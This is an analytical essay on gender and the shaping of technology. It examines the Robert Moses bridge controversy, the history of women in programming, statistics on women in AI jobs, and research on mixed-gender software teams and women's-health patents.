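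But she denies that everything is interpretation. Sociotechnical systems "are not merely performed symbolically; they are also enacted materially", she writes. The contraceptive pill gave its users a four-week cycle whatever they thought of it. In the Digital City, somebody with an old computer and a slow modem could not run the graphical interface, however they interpreted it. Grint and Woolgar could reply that we know about the pill and the modem only through descriptions, but that is equally true of everything else, so it gives no reason to doubt these cases in particular.

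Wajcman's other reply is about whose interpretation counts. She argues that standardising a system means overriding the experience of people who are not standard, some of whom were never in a position to object. She concludes that feminists sometimes have "no choice but to invoke interest explanations". The microwave is a reasonable example. If the home economists and the engineers disagreed about whether an oven that left food pale was good enough, the engineers' higher status mattered, and an analysis that only listed the two views would leave out why one of them won.

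Grint and Woolgar's warning is still a useful rule of method, because critics of technology sometimes look at an object and decide what it does to people and what its makers wanted without checking either. The best-known example in the field has this problem, and Woolgar was one of the people who argued about it.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that Robert Moses, the unelected official who controlled the building of New York's roads and parks for decades, had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island built low to keep buses off his parkways. In Winner's account, this would keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from Jones Beach, Moses's prized seaside park. Wajcman and Donald MacKenzie reprinted the article in their 1985 collection and used the bridges in their introduction to argue against determinism. Joerges, in *Do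 Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), suspects that many later writers picked up the story from that collection.

Winner took the story of Moses's low bridges from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges, a German sociologist, found that Caro relied on two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, claimed to know what Moses wanted and told Caro that he had ordered bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described noticing how low one bridge seemed, buying a yardstick and measuring the next one at eleven feet at the kerb. "I knew right then what the old son of a gun had done", he said, inferring Moses's intent from the height of the bridge.

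Joerges gave several reasons for doubt. American parkways were landscaped roads for pleasure driving, and nearly all of them barred buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have let buses in. People could reach Long Island's beaches by railway and ordinary roads. Engineers told Joerges that raising bridges for traffic that the rules kept out would have wasted money. Joerges did call Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist", meaning that Moses carried out policies that left racial inequality as it was, but he did not think the bridges were evidence of it.

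The historian Kenneth Jackson later took the same side. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* quotes him as saying that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had attributed their height to cost. A bus company's summer 1937 timetable lists several daily buses from Flushing, Queens, to Jones Beach.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, also had doubts. In Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, he pointed out that Moses had given Harlem one of the finest public pools of the 1930s, though he also recorded plenty of bigotry on Moses's part, including elaborate attempts to discourage non-white visitors from certain parks. He was the first in the debate to measure other people's bridges. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, he compared twenty original crossings on Moses's Southern State Parkway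 with twenty on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower. The eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, and four were below eight feet.

The measurements damage the argument that Moses only did what everybody did. They also make Shapiro's account more believable than it looked in 1999. They don't rule out cost as a reason, since a lower bridge is cheaper. The rules already excluded buses, but Shapiro told Caro that Moses knew a later government could change the rules more easily than a bridge. It is now more likely than not that Moses wanted the bridges low enough to stop buses. It is harder to say how much of his reason was race, how much class and how much a dislike of buses on a scenic road, because Shapiro's memory is almost the only evidence.

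The *Washington Post* checked the story about Robert Moses's bridges in 2021. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* treated the result as a refutation, but Campanella, whose measurements the newspaper used, thought the story held up.

In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal. They said that people at Brunel University had known of the problems with the Moses bridge story since 1992, but they declined to take Joerges' side because doing so would imply that somebody had "definitively established Moses' true intentions". They treated the story as an urban legend that people will keep retelling and never finish, and concluded that artefacts are ambivalent, so that technology both does and does not have politics.

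Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that urban legends have no author or documents behind them, and this story has both. He also denied that his main aim had been to prove Winner wrong about Moses. He wanted teachers to be careful with a good parable, and he doubted that any object controls people in the way Winner described. James (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, recalled that some readers thought Woolgar and Cooper were abandoning a researcher's duty to settle the question or keep quiet, while others thought they had usefully shown how rare conclusive evidence is. Woolgar and Cooper's caution about motives is sensible, but they were wrong to predict that the question would not move forward. A timetable and a set of measurements changed what it is reasonable to believe, though neither settled the question.

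Joerges put the power in the rules about who may use a place. Some of Caro's own account supports this. In the passage that NYC Urbanism quotes, buses needed permits to enter the state parks, and Black groups found it very difficult to get them. Moses also stopped the railway from building a branch line to Jones Beach. Those measures could have kept people away whatever the bridges' height. But Joerges goes too far if he means that the height had no effect. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that hit a low bridge on the Southern State Parkway long after any policy of Moses's had lapsed.

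The dispute is a reason for feminist studies of design to be wary of Koppelman's method, because an object's shape is usually compatible with several motives. A bridge may be low because of prejudice, thrift or a taste for rustic stonework, and a shaver may have no visible screws because its designers had a low opinion of women's technical ability or because they were guessing what would sell. To choose between such motives, a researcher needs to compare the object with similar products, as Campanella did, or get the designers' own explanation, as Berg did. A design's effects need separate evidence. Even if Shapiro's memory was perfect, we could not learn from it how many families stayed away from Jones Beach because of the bridges and how many because of the fare, the permits or the reception they expected.

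Winner thought a technology could be political without anyone intending it, and the bridges take up only three paragraphs of his article. He also discussed the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and tens of thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Winner did not claim that anyone had plotted this. The researchers were solving the problems that large growers brought to them.

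## Who builds software and AI, and why are most of them men?

Users can change a technology later, but the people who make the first version of software and artificial intelligence (AI) are usually men. In the United States, men took 74% of the AI jobs filled in 2025, compared with half of other jobs, according to LinkedIn figures in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Programming is a good test of Wajcman's rejection of essentialism because it began only in the 1940s and historians can trace it from the start.

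### Hiring people like the last ones

ENIAC, at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the first electronic computers. Its male engineers recruited six women to set it up for each calculation and expected the work to be trivial. In *Making Programming Masculine*, Ensmenger (2010) describes how the women learned the wiring diagrams and could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. One of them, Betty Holberton, recalled persuading the mathematician John von Neumann to include an instruction that stopped the machine. Like Wajcman's munitions workers, she improved a design because she worked with the equipment.

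By the 1960s employers were so short of programmers that a New York firm tested prisoners at Sing Sing. In 1967 the *Cosmopolitan* article "The Computer Girls" reported that the United States had more than 20,000 women programmers and called for 20,000 more.

Nobody could agree on what made a good programmer, so employers relied on multiple-choice aptitude tests. By 1962, about 80% of businesses used one, and half of those used IBM's, according to *Programmer aptitude?*, a page on Ensmenger's website The Computer Boys. About 700,000 people took the IBM test in 1967. It emphasised mathematics, which men were more likely to have studied, although many people in the industry had decided business programming didn't require it. A 1968 study described a successful team that included a former farmer, a musician and a former secretary, and rated its mathematics graduate the least competent member.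 Men also had better access to the answers, which circulated in all-male college fraternities and Elks lodges, according to Stanford University's Clayman Institute for Gender Research.

Still, the tests let some women in. Many firms tested all their staff, so a secretary could become a programmer without a degree.

Some employers also used personality profiles, which were more clearly slanted toward men. Dallis Perry and William Cannon, psychologists at the System Development Corporation, which trained thousands of programmers, used a 400-question survey of likes and dislikes to describe the typical programmer. Employers could then look for applicants who gave similar answers. Programmers had much in common with other professionals but stood out for "their disinterest in people". A 1970 review found that only four occupations scored higher than programmers on masculinity.

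Ensmenger sees little evidence that men were naturally better suited to programming, and he doubts that anyone designed the tests to keep women out. He thinks the hiring pattern reinforced itself. Employers selected detached, mathematical men, these men filled the trade, and people concluded that programmers ought to be like them. This resembles the I-methodology, except that employers rather than designers treated the people already present as the standard.

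Perry and Cannon later found the same lack of interest in people among women programmers, which suggests one way a team can add women without changing its outlook, as in the Digital City.

### The machine grade

In Britain, much of the separation between men's and women's work came from the pay system. The civil service put the women who operated its office machines in a separate "machine grade", with lower pay than other grades and little chance of promotion, according to a review of *Programmed Inequality*, a book by the historian Mar Hicks. Because their labour was cheap, managers had a reason to split other work into tasks that the grade could do. The government introduced equal pay in 1955, but only for men and women in the same grade, and the machine grade had no men. As a result, equal pay did not help 54% of women civil servants, according to a figure from Hicks quoted in the web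 history *Women Computers & Typists*.

The low grade reflected who did the work rather than how hard it was, and computer companies used the association between women and low-grade work in their marketing. *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, an extract from Hicks's book in The MIT Press Reader, describes how IBM told women to work on the computers in the window of its New York headquarters so that the machines would look "easy to use".

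Hicks argues in *Programmed Inequality* that men took over computing when it became important, and that the British state's neglect of women, its largest trained technical workforce, helped to ruin the country's computer industry, which had almost disappeared by 1974. The evidence on grades and pay is strong. The claim about the industry is harder to accept as it stands, because American firms also treated women as cheap labour and came to dominate the world market. But the neglect may have done more harm in Britain, where the civil service was the largest computer user.

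### Did men really take over?

Ensmenger writes that most computer work, and programming in particular, began as women's work and that somebody had to make it masculine. Thomas Misa, a historian at the University of Minnesota, disputes this in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (2021). He used membership and attendance lists from computer user groups and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, to classify about 50,000 people by first name. In 1948, 27 of the society's 357 members whose names revealed their sex were women, or 7.6%.

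His figures fall into three periods:

- Until about 1960, women made up between none and about a tenth of the people on the lists.
- Their share then grew, slowly in the 1960s and faster later, until it peaked at 38% of the computing workforce in the mid-1980s.
- It fell after that, to 27% by 2011.

Women's share rose in the 1960s and 1970s, when it should have fallen if employers' tests and the new professional societies had pushed women out. The tests may have slowed the rise, but that is a much smaller claim and harder to check.

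Misa's lists cover people whose employers sent them to meetings, so they probably miss junior coders and machine operators, among whom women were more common. But surveys by the trade magazine *Business Automation* support him. Women were under 15% of programmers in its 1960 survey and 21% in 1971. Ensmenger's figure of about 30% for the late 1960s rests on a 1974 source that, Misa points out, mentions women on only two pages. Both historians accept the first official figure, 22.5% in 1970. Ensmenger himself wrote in a 2003 article that people generally considered programming a male profession by the start of the 1960s, which leaves little time for it to have been a female one.

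Misa makes the stronger argument about the numbers. Ensmenger's evidence still explains how employers came to picture a programmer as a solitary man, but women kept entering the field for another twenty years despite that image. Misa suggests that the later fall in women's participation may have been caused by the personal computer, computer games and films such as *Revenge of the Nerds* (1984), which made the computer enthusiast a male hero. He argues that these changes came at the right time but doesn't show that they caused the fall.

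### Counting women in AI

Current figures for women's share in AI range from 13% to 42%, mainly because they cover different groups of people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, includes two of the widest counts. LinkedIn classifies its members by the skills and jobs on their profiles. It uses the gender they state or, if they state none, infers it from their pronouns or first name. The data company Zeki identifies people from their published output, such as research papers, datasets and new models. The report does not explain alongside the results how Zeki assigned gender.

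Besides these two counts, the table shows women's share of new bachelor's degrees in information and communication technology, collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Country | Technology bachelor's degrees, 2023 (OECD) | AI talent, 2025 (LinkedIn) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16% | 35% | 30% |
| United States | 24% | 34% | 28% |
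| United Kingdom | 18% | 30% | 27% |
| Sweden | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Spain | 15% | 29% | 23% |
| Germany | 21% | 25% | 22% |
| Brazil | 17% | 23% | 20% |

LinkedIn's figure is higher than Zeki's in all nineteen countries that both cover. A likely reason is that LinkedIn includes people who apply AI in ordinary companies, while Zeki includes only those who publish or invent something. Outside the table, Romania has the highest share on LinkedIn, at 42%, and Japan has the lowest in Zeki's data, at 17.5%.

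Neither count covers China, although Chinese organisations produced 30 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2025. First names are also a poor guide to gender when writing them in the Latin alphabet removes that information, as it does for many Chinese names.

It's also unclear whether women's share of AI talent is growing. Stanford HAI reports that it has been mostly flat since 2016 in LinkedIn's data and since 2010 in Zeki's. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that among LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills, women's share rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, and that the gender gap narrowed in 74 of 75 countries. Both LinkedIn results come from the same website, so the difference must come from how AI talent is defined. The rise in listed skills could mean that more women took up AI engineering, or that women who already did it began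 listing it on their profiles.

National figures can also mislead when they compare women only with women in other countries. DT Next reports that Indian women score 1.9 and American women 1.71 on the AI Index's measure of AI skills, but these scores don't show how either group compares with men. Women are 31% of AI talent in India and 34% in the United States.

### Which jobs women have

Women's share of the workforce differs more between jobs than between most countries. AI laboratories often use the title "member of technical staff" for the people who do research and write the software. Women got 18% of those jobs in the United States in 2025, according to Axios, and the median advertised salary this year is $223,000. They got about half of the jobs as data annotators, who label examples from which AI systems learn, at a median of $51,000. In LinkedIn's 2018 count, the source of the often-quoted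 figure that 22% of AI professionals are women, women were more often data analysts, researchers and information managers, while men were more often software engineers and heads of engineering, according to CXOToday. Cockburn found much the same division of work between men and women in the warehouses and X-ray departments she studied.

Women's share of senior AI roles is also low. They are 20% of heads of AI and 26% of directors of AI, according to the same LinkedIn study, as reported in Burleigh (2026), *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*. Across 27 countries, women hold 13% of technical posts in the top management of AI companies. Carrier Management (2026) puts the figure at about 19% in other sectors, and reports that women hold 27% of AI jobs at AI companies and 31% elsewhere.

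After allowing for country and type of role, LinkedIn also estimated that women's share of jobs is about 15 percentage points lower in top management than in junior posts, nearly 10 points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and about five points lower at AI companies than at other firms, according to The Persistent. So the kind of work matters more than the kind of company, and an AI company that hired the same share of women as companies in other industries would still have far more men than women in its AI jobs.

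### Why the gap exists

Most of the gender gap in AI hiring exists before anybody applies for a job. In 2024 American women earned 27% of bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of doctorates in fields related to AI software, according to Stanford HAI, although they earn nearly 60% of all degrees. They made up 26% of AI hires, which is close to their share of graduates in these fields. But the supply of graduates doesn't explain why women got only 18% of the jobs as members of technical staff.

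The small number of women who earned computing degrees in the past may explain some of the shortage of women in senior posts. Misa quotes a survey of university computing departments in which women's share of bachelor's degrees had fallen to 11.2% by 2009. Those graduates are now about forty, the age at which many people reach management. If this is the main cause, women's share of senior posts should rise over the next decade as later graduates are promoted, even if companies change nothing. A flat share would be evidence against this explanation.

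The supply of women technology graduates is a poor explanation for differences between countries in women's share of AI. In the table, Sweden has the highest share of women among technology graduates but a middling share in AI, while Italy has one of the lowest shares among graduates and the highest in AI. Part of the mismatch may arise because AI employers also recruit mathematicians, physicists and statisticians, and because people move between countries.

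Supply also doesn't explain why fewer women choose these subjects. Lack of access to classes is an unlikely reason in the United States, since girls and boys mostly attend the same schools. Women may, on average, be less interested in the work. Burleigh reports that women are 22% less likely than men to use AI regularly in their jobs and more worried about its effects. The programmers Perry and Cannon studied preferred things to people, which would also fit this explanation if fewer women than men have that preference.

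If interests of this kind were fixed, women's share should be steady over time and similar everywhere. Misa's figures rule out any large fixed difference, because women's share of computing rose from 22.5% to 38% and fell back to 27% in about forty years. The range from 23% in Brazil to 42% in Romania also counts against it. A smaller difference is still possible, since women are below half of AI talent in every country LinkedIn covers and were below half of computing even at its peak. But interests can change with the image of the job. A girl who saw only male enthusiasts in films and games in the 1980s had less reason to think computing was for her, so interest and culture are hard to separate.

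Ensmenger finds cultural explanations the most convincing, particularly the masculine culture among programmers that discourages women from entering. If culture also drives out women who have already joined, their share should fall as careers advance. It does at the top, but not only in AI. Business Chief's *Women's Leadership Growth Stalls Across Global Markets* reports that women are 44% of workers and 31% of leaders across all industries. Women also hold only 29% of entry-level AI jobs, according to Shopifreaks' *Women hold 31% of AI leadership roles* (2026), so later departures can't be the main cause of the overall gap. All of these counts are snapshots, so they can't distinguish women who left from women whose employers passed them over for promotion. That would require following the same people for years.

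Biased hiring would leave women with fewer job offers than equally qualified men for the same posts. The best evidence of it comes from the 1960s, when employers used a mathematics test for work that often needed no mathematics, and anyone with a friend in the right fraternity could get the answers. The 10-point gap in LinkedIn's analysis is weaker evidence, because the company counted people who were hired, not those who applied. A few large AI companies could settle much of the question by publishing the number of applicants, interviews and offers by gender for each post.

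These explanations can all be partly true and can reinforce one another. If few women study computing, managers get used to hiring men, the field keeps its male image, and fewer girls choose the subject. This is close to what Wajcman means by mutual shaping. The share of women on a team is therefore a poor measure of how fair its employer is, since a fair employer may face a shortage of women that others created.

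### Race, class and nationality

The people who build AI differ from everyone else in race as well as gender. At every level, Hispanic, Black, Native American and Pacific Islander students earn a smaller share of American degrees in AI software than of American degrees overall, while Asian students earn a larger share. The same Stanford figures also break down university computing staff by race and sex together. Asian men hold more than their share of posts, and women of every group except Asian women hold less than theirs. Counts by race or sex alone would not show that Asian women differ from both Asian men and other women.

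Many of the people training to build AI in the United States grew up abroad, unlike most Americans who use it. Students from abroad earned 67% of US master's degrees and 55% of US doctorates in AI software in 2024. They may know more than their American classmates about how a product would work in India or Brazil, and less about an American clinic or benefits office. Men and women from the same country would share much of that knowledge.

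There is very little data on developers' class backgrounds, and none of the workforce figures above record what people's parents did or earned. Access to computing courses at school gives some indication. Only 44% of small American high schools teach basic computer science, against 91% of large ones, and schools that receive federal money for poor pupils are slightly less likely to offer it than others (60% against 65%). A course is available to 70% of Native American students, compared with 91% of Asian students. The field also selects heavily on education. About 42% of the American authors and inventors in Zeki's data have a doctorate and another 34% have a master's degree. A laboratory that hired equal numbers of men and women from this group could still have almost no staff who had left school at eighteen.

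## Do mixed-gender technical teams work differently?

Most technical teams have few women or none. The evidence on whether mixed-gender teams work differently comes mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, much of it in public. Anyone can propose a change to a public project by sending a pull request, and the people who run the project decide whether to merge it into the code. GitHub records every step, so researchers can study millions of these decisions. But they can't assign people to teams, so almost everything they have found is a correlation.

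### Whose changes get accepted

The best-known study, Terrell and colleagues' *Gender differences and bias in open source* (2016), examined about three million GitHub pull requests from 2010 to 2015. GitHub doesn't ask for users' gender, so the researchers looked up e-mail addresses on the social network Google+, where people had stated their gender. They expected women to do worse, but projects merged 78.7% of women's requests and 74.6% of men's.

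Most of that gap arises because a larger share of women's requests came from insiders, who own the project or have permission to change it. The published totals and margins of error imply that insiders made about two-thirds of women's requests and just over half of men's. They also imply that the acceptance rates for insiders were about 87% for women and 86% for men. Among outsiders, the rates were 62.1% for women and 60.7% for men.

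Terrell and colleagues compared people whose gender was obvious from their name and picture with people whose profiles gave no clue. Visible gender made little difference for insiders. Among outsiders, women's acceptance rate was 12.0% lower when their gender was visible, and men's was 3.8% lower. Visibly female outsiders had a lower acceptance rate than visibly male ones.

This may be bias, but the women with anonymous profiles and the women with visible ones are different people, and the drop for men suggests that the two groups of users differ in other ways too. When the researchers compared only requests that were similar in other respects, such as the size of the change, men and women with neutral profiles did about equally well, while men with visible profiles were 1.2% ahead of women with visible profiles. Terrell and colleagues write that the study does not prove bias, and that the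 overall difference between men and women is about a quarter of the size that studies of sex discrimination in hiring typically find.

Later work on the same question is mixed. Sultana and colleagues (2022), in *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects*, analysed 14 sets of code reviews and found that women with neutral profiles had better odds of acceptance in three projects. Brooke (2025), in *Interact and React*, studied 11 years of work on React, a widely used web development toolkit created by Facebook. Men had 24.6% of their pull requests merged, compared with 20.4% for women. Users whose gender she couldn't infer had the lowest rate, at 4.0%, so anonymity was no obvious advantage, although many of them may have contributed only briefly. React is one company's project and could easily treat newcomers differently from the average GitHub project. Still, women's higher overall acceptance rate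 is clearly not a general rule.

*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged the same pull request with only the stated author changed. According to the paper, they were more likely to reject it if they believed a woman or an automated program had written it than if they believed a man had, a difference that the quality of the code can't explain. The experiment shows that such bias can occur, but the GitHub data are a better guide to how much it matters in ordinary work, and the gap in those data is small.

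### Do mixed teams get more done?

In *Gender and Tenure Diversity in GitHub Teams* (2015), Vasilescu, Posnett and colleagues started from 23,016 projects with at least four contributors each. They measured productivity by counting each three-month period's commits, the changes that programmers save. They measured gender diversity with the Blau index, the chance that two team members picked at random differ in gender. It is 0 for an all-male team and 0.5 for an even split.

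After allowing for team size, project age and total project activity, they found that more diverse teams made more commits. They found no significant link between gender diversity and how many people joined or left. A July 2015 erratum corrected the team sizes in the analysis without changing these conclusions.

The effect on commits is very small. The researchers estimate that gender diversity and diversity of experience together explained between 1% and 2.5% of the variation in output. In the corrected figures, gender alone accounts for only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the variation that the model explains. Commits are also a rough measure, because one programmer may save ten small changes where another saves one large one. The researchers analysed only projects in which a woman had committed code at some point, so the result applies to changes in the gender balance of teams that already included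 women, not to a woman joining an all-male team.

The GitHub result can't show cause either. Women may make a team more productive, or a lively project may attract more people of both sexes. A controlled experiment by Gómez and colleagues avoided this problem by having people program in pairs. Sarmento, Massoni and colleagues report in *Gender Diversity and Community Smells* that pairs of men, pairs of women and mixed pairs were about equally productive. Programming in pairs is not much like working with thirty volunteers online, so the experiment doesn't refute the GitHub finding, but it doesn't support the idea that the mix itself raises output.

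*An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality* (Cynthia and Roy, 2025) compared 39 mixed-gender AI software projects with 156 single-sex ones, all attached to academic papers. Other users copied the mixed projects more often (a median of 42 copies against 22). The mixed projects' code was generally simpler and had fewer "code smells", patterns that suggest it will be hard to maintain, but an automatic checker raised more security warnings about it. Cynthia and Roy ran no significance tests on code quality because some groups were too small, with only five mixed projects in the medium-sized category. They rightly call these findings exploratory, although their conclusion refers to the "significant impact" of gender diversity.

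### Signs of poor communication

A "community smell" is a pattern in how a team communicates that suggests trouble later. Catolino, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Diversity and Women in Software Teams*, used software that reconstructs who talks to whom, and counted four such patterns:

- Organisational silo: groups hardly communicate with each other except through one or two people.
- Black cloud: members have too many messages to follow because nobody has organised the communication.
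- Lone wolf: someone works without regard to what colleagues are doing or have decided.
- Radio silence: one person stands in the middle of all communication between groups.

One study compared 20 all-male projects with 20 mixed ones, picked at random from Vasilescu and colleagues' data. The all-male projects averaged seven community smells (signs of poor communication or organisation in a team) and the mixed ones three, and team size did not explain the difference. This is the strongest result in favour of mixed teams, but it comes from few projects. It also cannot show that the women were the reason, because teams that communicate well may find it easier to recruit and keep women.

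Catolino and colleagues then looked only at the mixed projects, to see whether having more women, or a more even balance, went with fewer smells. A more even balance went with fewer black clouds. They describe the presence of women as helping with radio silence, but their results show the opposite, with about one extra case for every 26 additional women. More women also went with more of the other three smells, although none of those associations was statistically significant. The comparison within mixed teams therefore supports the headline finding for one smell out of four.

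Working programmers are doubtful as well. In a follow-up survey, *Gender diversity and community smells* (2020), many participants did not think gender diversity helped with communication problems, and those who did were drawing on their own experience. Sarmento and colleagues put similar questions to 184 Brazilian developers in 2021, who rated gender diversity less important than experience or team size. People can be wrong about what makes their teams work, so these surveys don't count as failed replications of the original comparison. A replication would have to repeat the measurements on new projects.

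Recent summaries make the evidence look clearer than it is. *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts* (2026) reports Vasilescu's measure as the share of pull requests accepted, but it was the number of commits. *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025) cites Vasilescu for the claim that mixed teams lose somewhat fewer people, but the GitHub analysis did not find this. Brooke incorrectly gives the penalty for visible women in Terrell's study as 15%. These errors are minor, but other researchers will cite these papers.

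### How a difference can appear out of nothing

Mixed-gender teams can make more commits than all-male teams even if women have no effect on anyone's output, because larger teams make more commits and are more likely to include a woman. For example, if a tenth of programmers were women, teams formed at random, and every programmer made 50 commits every three months, about 34 of 100 four-person teams and 96 of 100 thirty-person teams would include a woman. The mixed teams would average about 1,160 commits over three months, and the all-male teams about 270.

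None of Cynthia and Roy's single-sex teams had more than six members, so they limited the mixed teams to the same range to avoid comparing big teams with small ones. This reduced the number of projects from 63 to 39. Project age can also distort the comparison, because an older project has had more time to attract both a woman and a following. Funding can too, because a company that pays its programmers can recruit more widely and get more done. Vasilescu's analysis controlled for size and age but not funding.

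Guessing gender from names also introduces errors. Vasilescu, Catolino, Brooke, and Cynthia and Roy all used a program called genderComputer, which has a reported precision of 93%. If a tool mislabeled 7% of people of either sex in a group of 900 men and 100 women, it would label 93 women and 63 men as women, so about 40% of the "women" would be men. Errors like these usually hide a real difference, because they mix the two groups. The program may do better in practice, as Cynthia and Roy found only seven mistakes when they checked 500 people by hand. However, mislabeling one man is enough to make an all-male team of four count as mixed.

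Researchers also leave out many people whose gender they cannot infer. Vasilescu and colleagues could infer a gender for only a third of contributors, and Brooke could not infer one for 45% of React's users. This may be partly because gender is hard to infer from Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, since China is first on her list of countries.

The last problem is that very few teams have several women. In Vasilescu's data, the median project had eight men and no women. When a team with one woman does well, a researcher can't easily tell whether the reason was her gender or her skill. The diversity index doesn't help much, because with a single woman it mostly measures team size. It is 0.375 if she has three male colleagues and 0.06 if she has 29.

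### Who reviews whose work

Women and men on the same team often do different jobs. At Google, where a colleague must approve engineers' code changes, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues found that women do about 25% fewer reviews than men. They identified several causes. Engineers tended to choose men to review their code, the software that recommends reviewers amplified that habit, and men and women differed in how they gained the credentials that reviewers need.

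Doing fewer reviews partly means a lighter workload, but it also gives an engineer less say in code that other people write, because a reviewer can hold up a change and ask for a different one. By this measure, women at Google had less say than would be expected from their numbers.

Google has also studied how reviewers treat the engineers whose code they review. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that white, male and younger engineers get less "pushback". They estimated that pushback takes up more than 1,000 extra hours of engineers' time a day at Google. In *Using research to make code review more equitable* (2022), Murphy-Hill defines pushback as the perception of unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change, so it measures how a review feels rather than how often reviewers reject good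 code.

In open projects, the division between women and men is between reporting problems and resolving them. On React's list of bugs and requests, 65% of women's actions were raising an item and 33% were resolving one, while men's actions were split almost evenly, at 49% each. React is an outlier in other ways, but Cynthia and Roy cite research by Trinkenreich and colleagues that points in the same direction. Nearly half of women's contributions to open-source software were not code, and fewer than 5% of projects had women among their core developers, who can usually change the main code directly and decide what else goes in.

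### Can one woman change a decision?

Vasilescu and colleagues describe two experiments that seem encouraging for mixed-gender teams. In 1996, Rogelberg and Rumery gave 96 teams of four students a survival exercise, asking them to rank by importance 12 items salvaged from a plane crash. Pilot tests had shown that people saw it as a task for men. The teams with three men and one woman made the best decisions, ahead of all-male teams, but they took no longer and were no more cohesive. Apesteguia and colleagues had teams of three students compete in an online business game. The teams with two men and one woman did best.

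Experiments are better evidence of cause than the GitHub records. But they measure how well the team did, and we can't tell from a good score whether the woman persuaded the men. She may have known the answer and won the argument, or the men may have listened to one another more carefully because she was there. Students who meet for one exercise also have no seniority, shared history or code that one of them has spent years defending.

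On real projects, a lone woman can't count on people judging her code without thinking of who wrote it. In the survey that Vasilescu and colleagues ran alongside their analysis, almost half of those who answered the question knew the gender of most of their teammates. One 23-year-old woman said that she had to either invent a male identity or leave a project. Another described her experience as mostly positive, particularly on the projects she led. Two anecdotes prove little, but authority plausibly matters more here than the number of women on a team. A woman who can merge code doesn't have to persuade someone else to accept her changes, as an outsider does.

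A better experiment would give one member of a technical team information the others lack, vary that person's sex and rank, and record whether the team uses the information.

### A faster team can build the same thing

The measures in this research do not reflect what the software is for. A commit that adds a help screen counts the same as one that deletes it, and a merged pull request shows only that somebody accepted the change. The founders of Amsterdam's Digital City could have written more code, argued less and communicated better, and still have left newcomers with keys that changed function from one program to the next.

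Brooke comes closest to linking the makeup of a team with the content of its work. She found that women's contributions to React focused more than men's on new or improved features and on managing the outside code the project depends on, and concluded that excluding women harms the software. But she sorted the contributions by keywords such as "introduce" and "launch", which shows roughly what kind of work people did but not whether men would have added the same features. React is also a tool for programmers, so a feature reaches ordinary users only through the choices of many other teams.

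The findings are more useful for judging whether a person's experience can influence a product at all. On its most plausible reading, Wajcman's argument assumes that people who notice a problem can do something about it. A woman who spots a flaw is less likely to get it fixed if she can report bugs but not resolve them, or if colleagues seldom ask her to review their work. Hiring more women should then change designs least on teams where women cannot approve changes. To test that, researchers would have to follow individual proposals from first suggestion to finished product, recording who made each one, who turned it down and which users it would have helped.

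## Do women and men build different things?

Studies of technical teams reveal little about whom a product serves. Economists and management researchers instead take a large set of patents or products, find out whether women or men created each one, and check who benefits from it. This method shows whether women's and men's products differ, but not how a maker's sex affected a design, because it leaves out what happens inside the team.

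Some earlier researchers looked for a feminine style. For *The Influence of the Designer's Gender* (Stilma, 2008), 64 first-year design students at a Dutch university each found one product by a woman and one by a man, then answered 21 questions about them. Answers to six questions differed significantly between the women's and men's products. The men's products more often consisted mainly of horizontal lines and the women's more often had patterns or plant themes, but colours, rounded shapes and soft surfaces did not differ significantly. The students knew who had designed each product, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. The biggest difference was in the intended audience rather than style, with students judging that 41% of the women's products and 9% of the men's had a theme aimed mainly at women. Larger studies have since concentrated on whom products are for.

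### Patents on women's health

Medicine makes this question easier to study because some conditions affect only one sex. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, analysed more than 430,000 US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. Mixed teams showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

The difference held even within narrow areas of invention. According to IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented*, a summary from the business school where Samila works, the researchers infer from this that women more often work in fields such as gynaecology and also notice chances to help women in fields that have no special connection with them, such as eye surgery. Patricia Bath, for example, invented a more precise treatment for cataracts, which are more common in women.

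The 35% is a relative difference. If, for example, 10% of all-male teams' patents concerned women's health, the figure for all-female teams would be 13.5%. If all-female teams filed 15% of all patents and all-male teams filed the rest, men would still produce about four-fifths of the patents on women's health. Raising the women's share of patents to half would increase the number on women's health by only about 12%, if the total number of patents stayed the same. The four-fifths and the 12% don't depend on the 10% used in the example. The gain would be much larger if women's patents were added to men's instead of replacing them.

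IESE Insight reports that female inventors were more likely than male inventors to patent inventions focused on women's health, and also on men's health. The second finding is hard to explain if inventors simply invent for themselves. Perhaps women pay more attention to differences between the sexes, or are more common in the specialisms that deal with them. Either would produce more patents on women's health without any special loyalty to other women.

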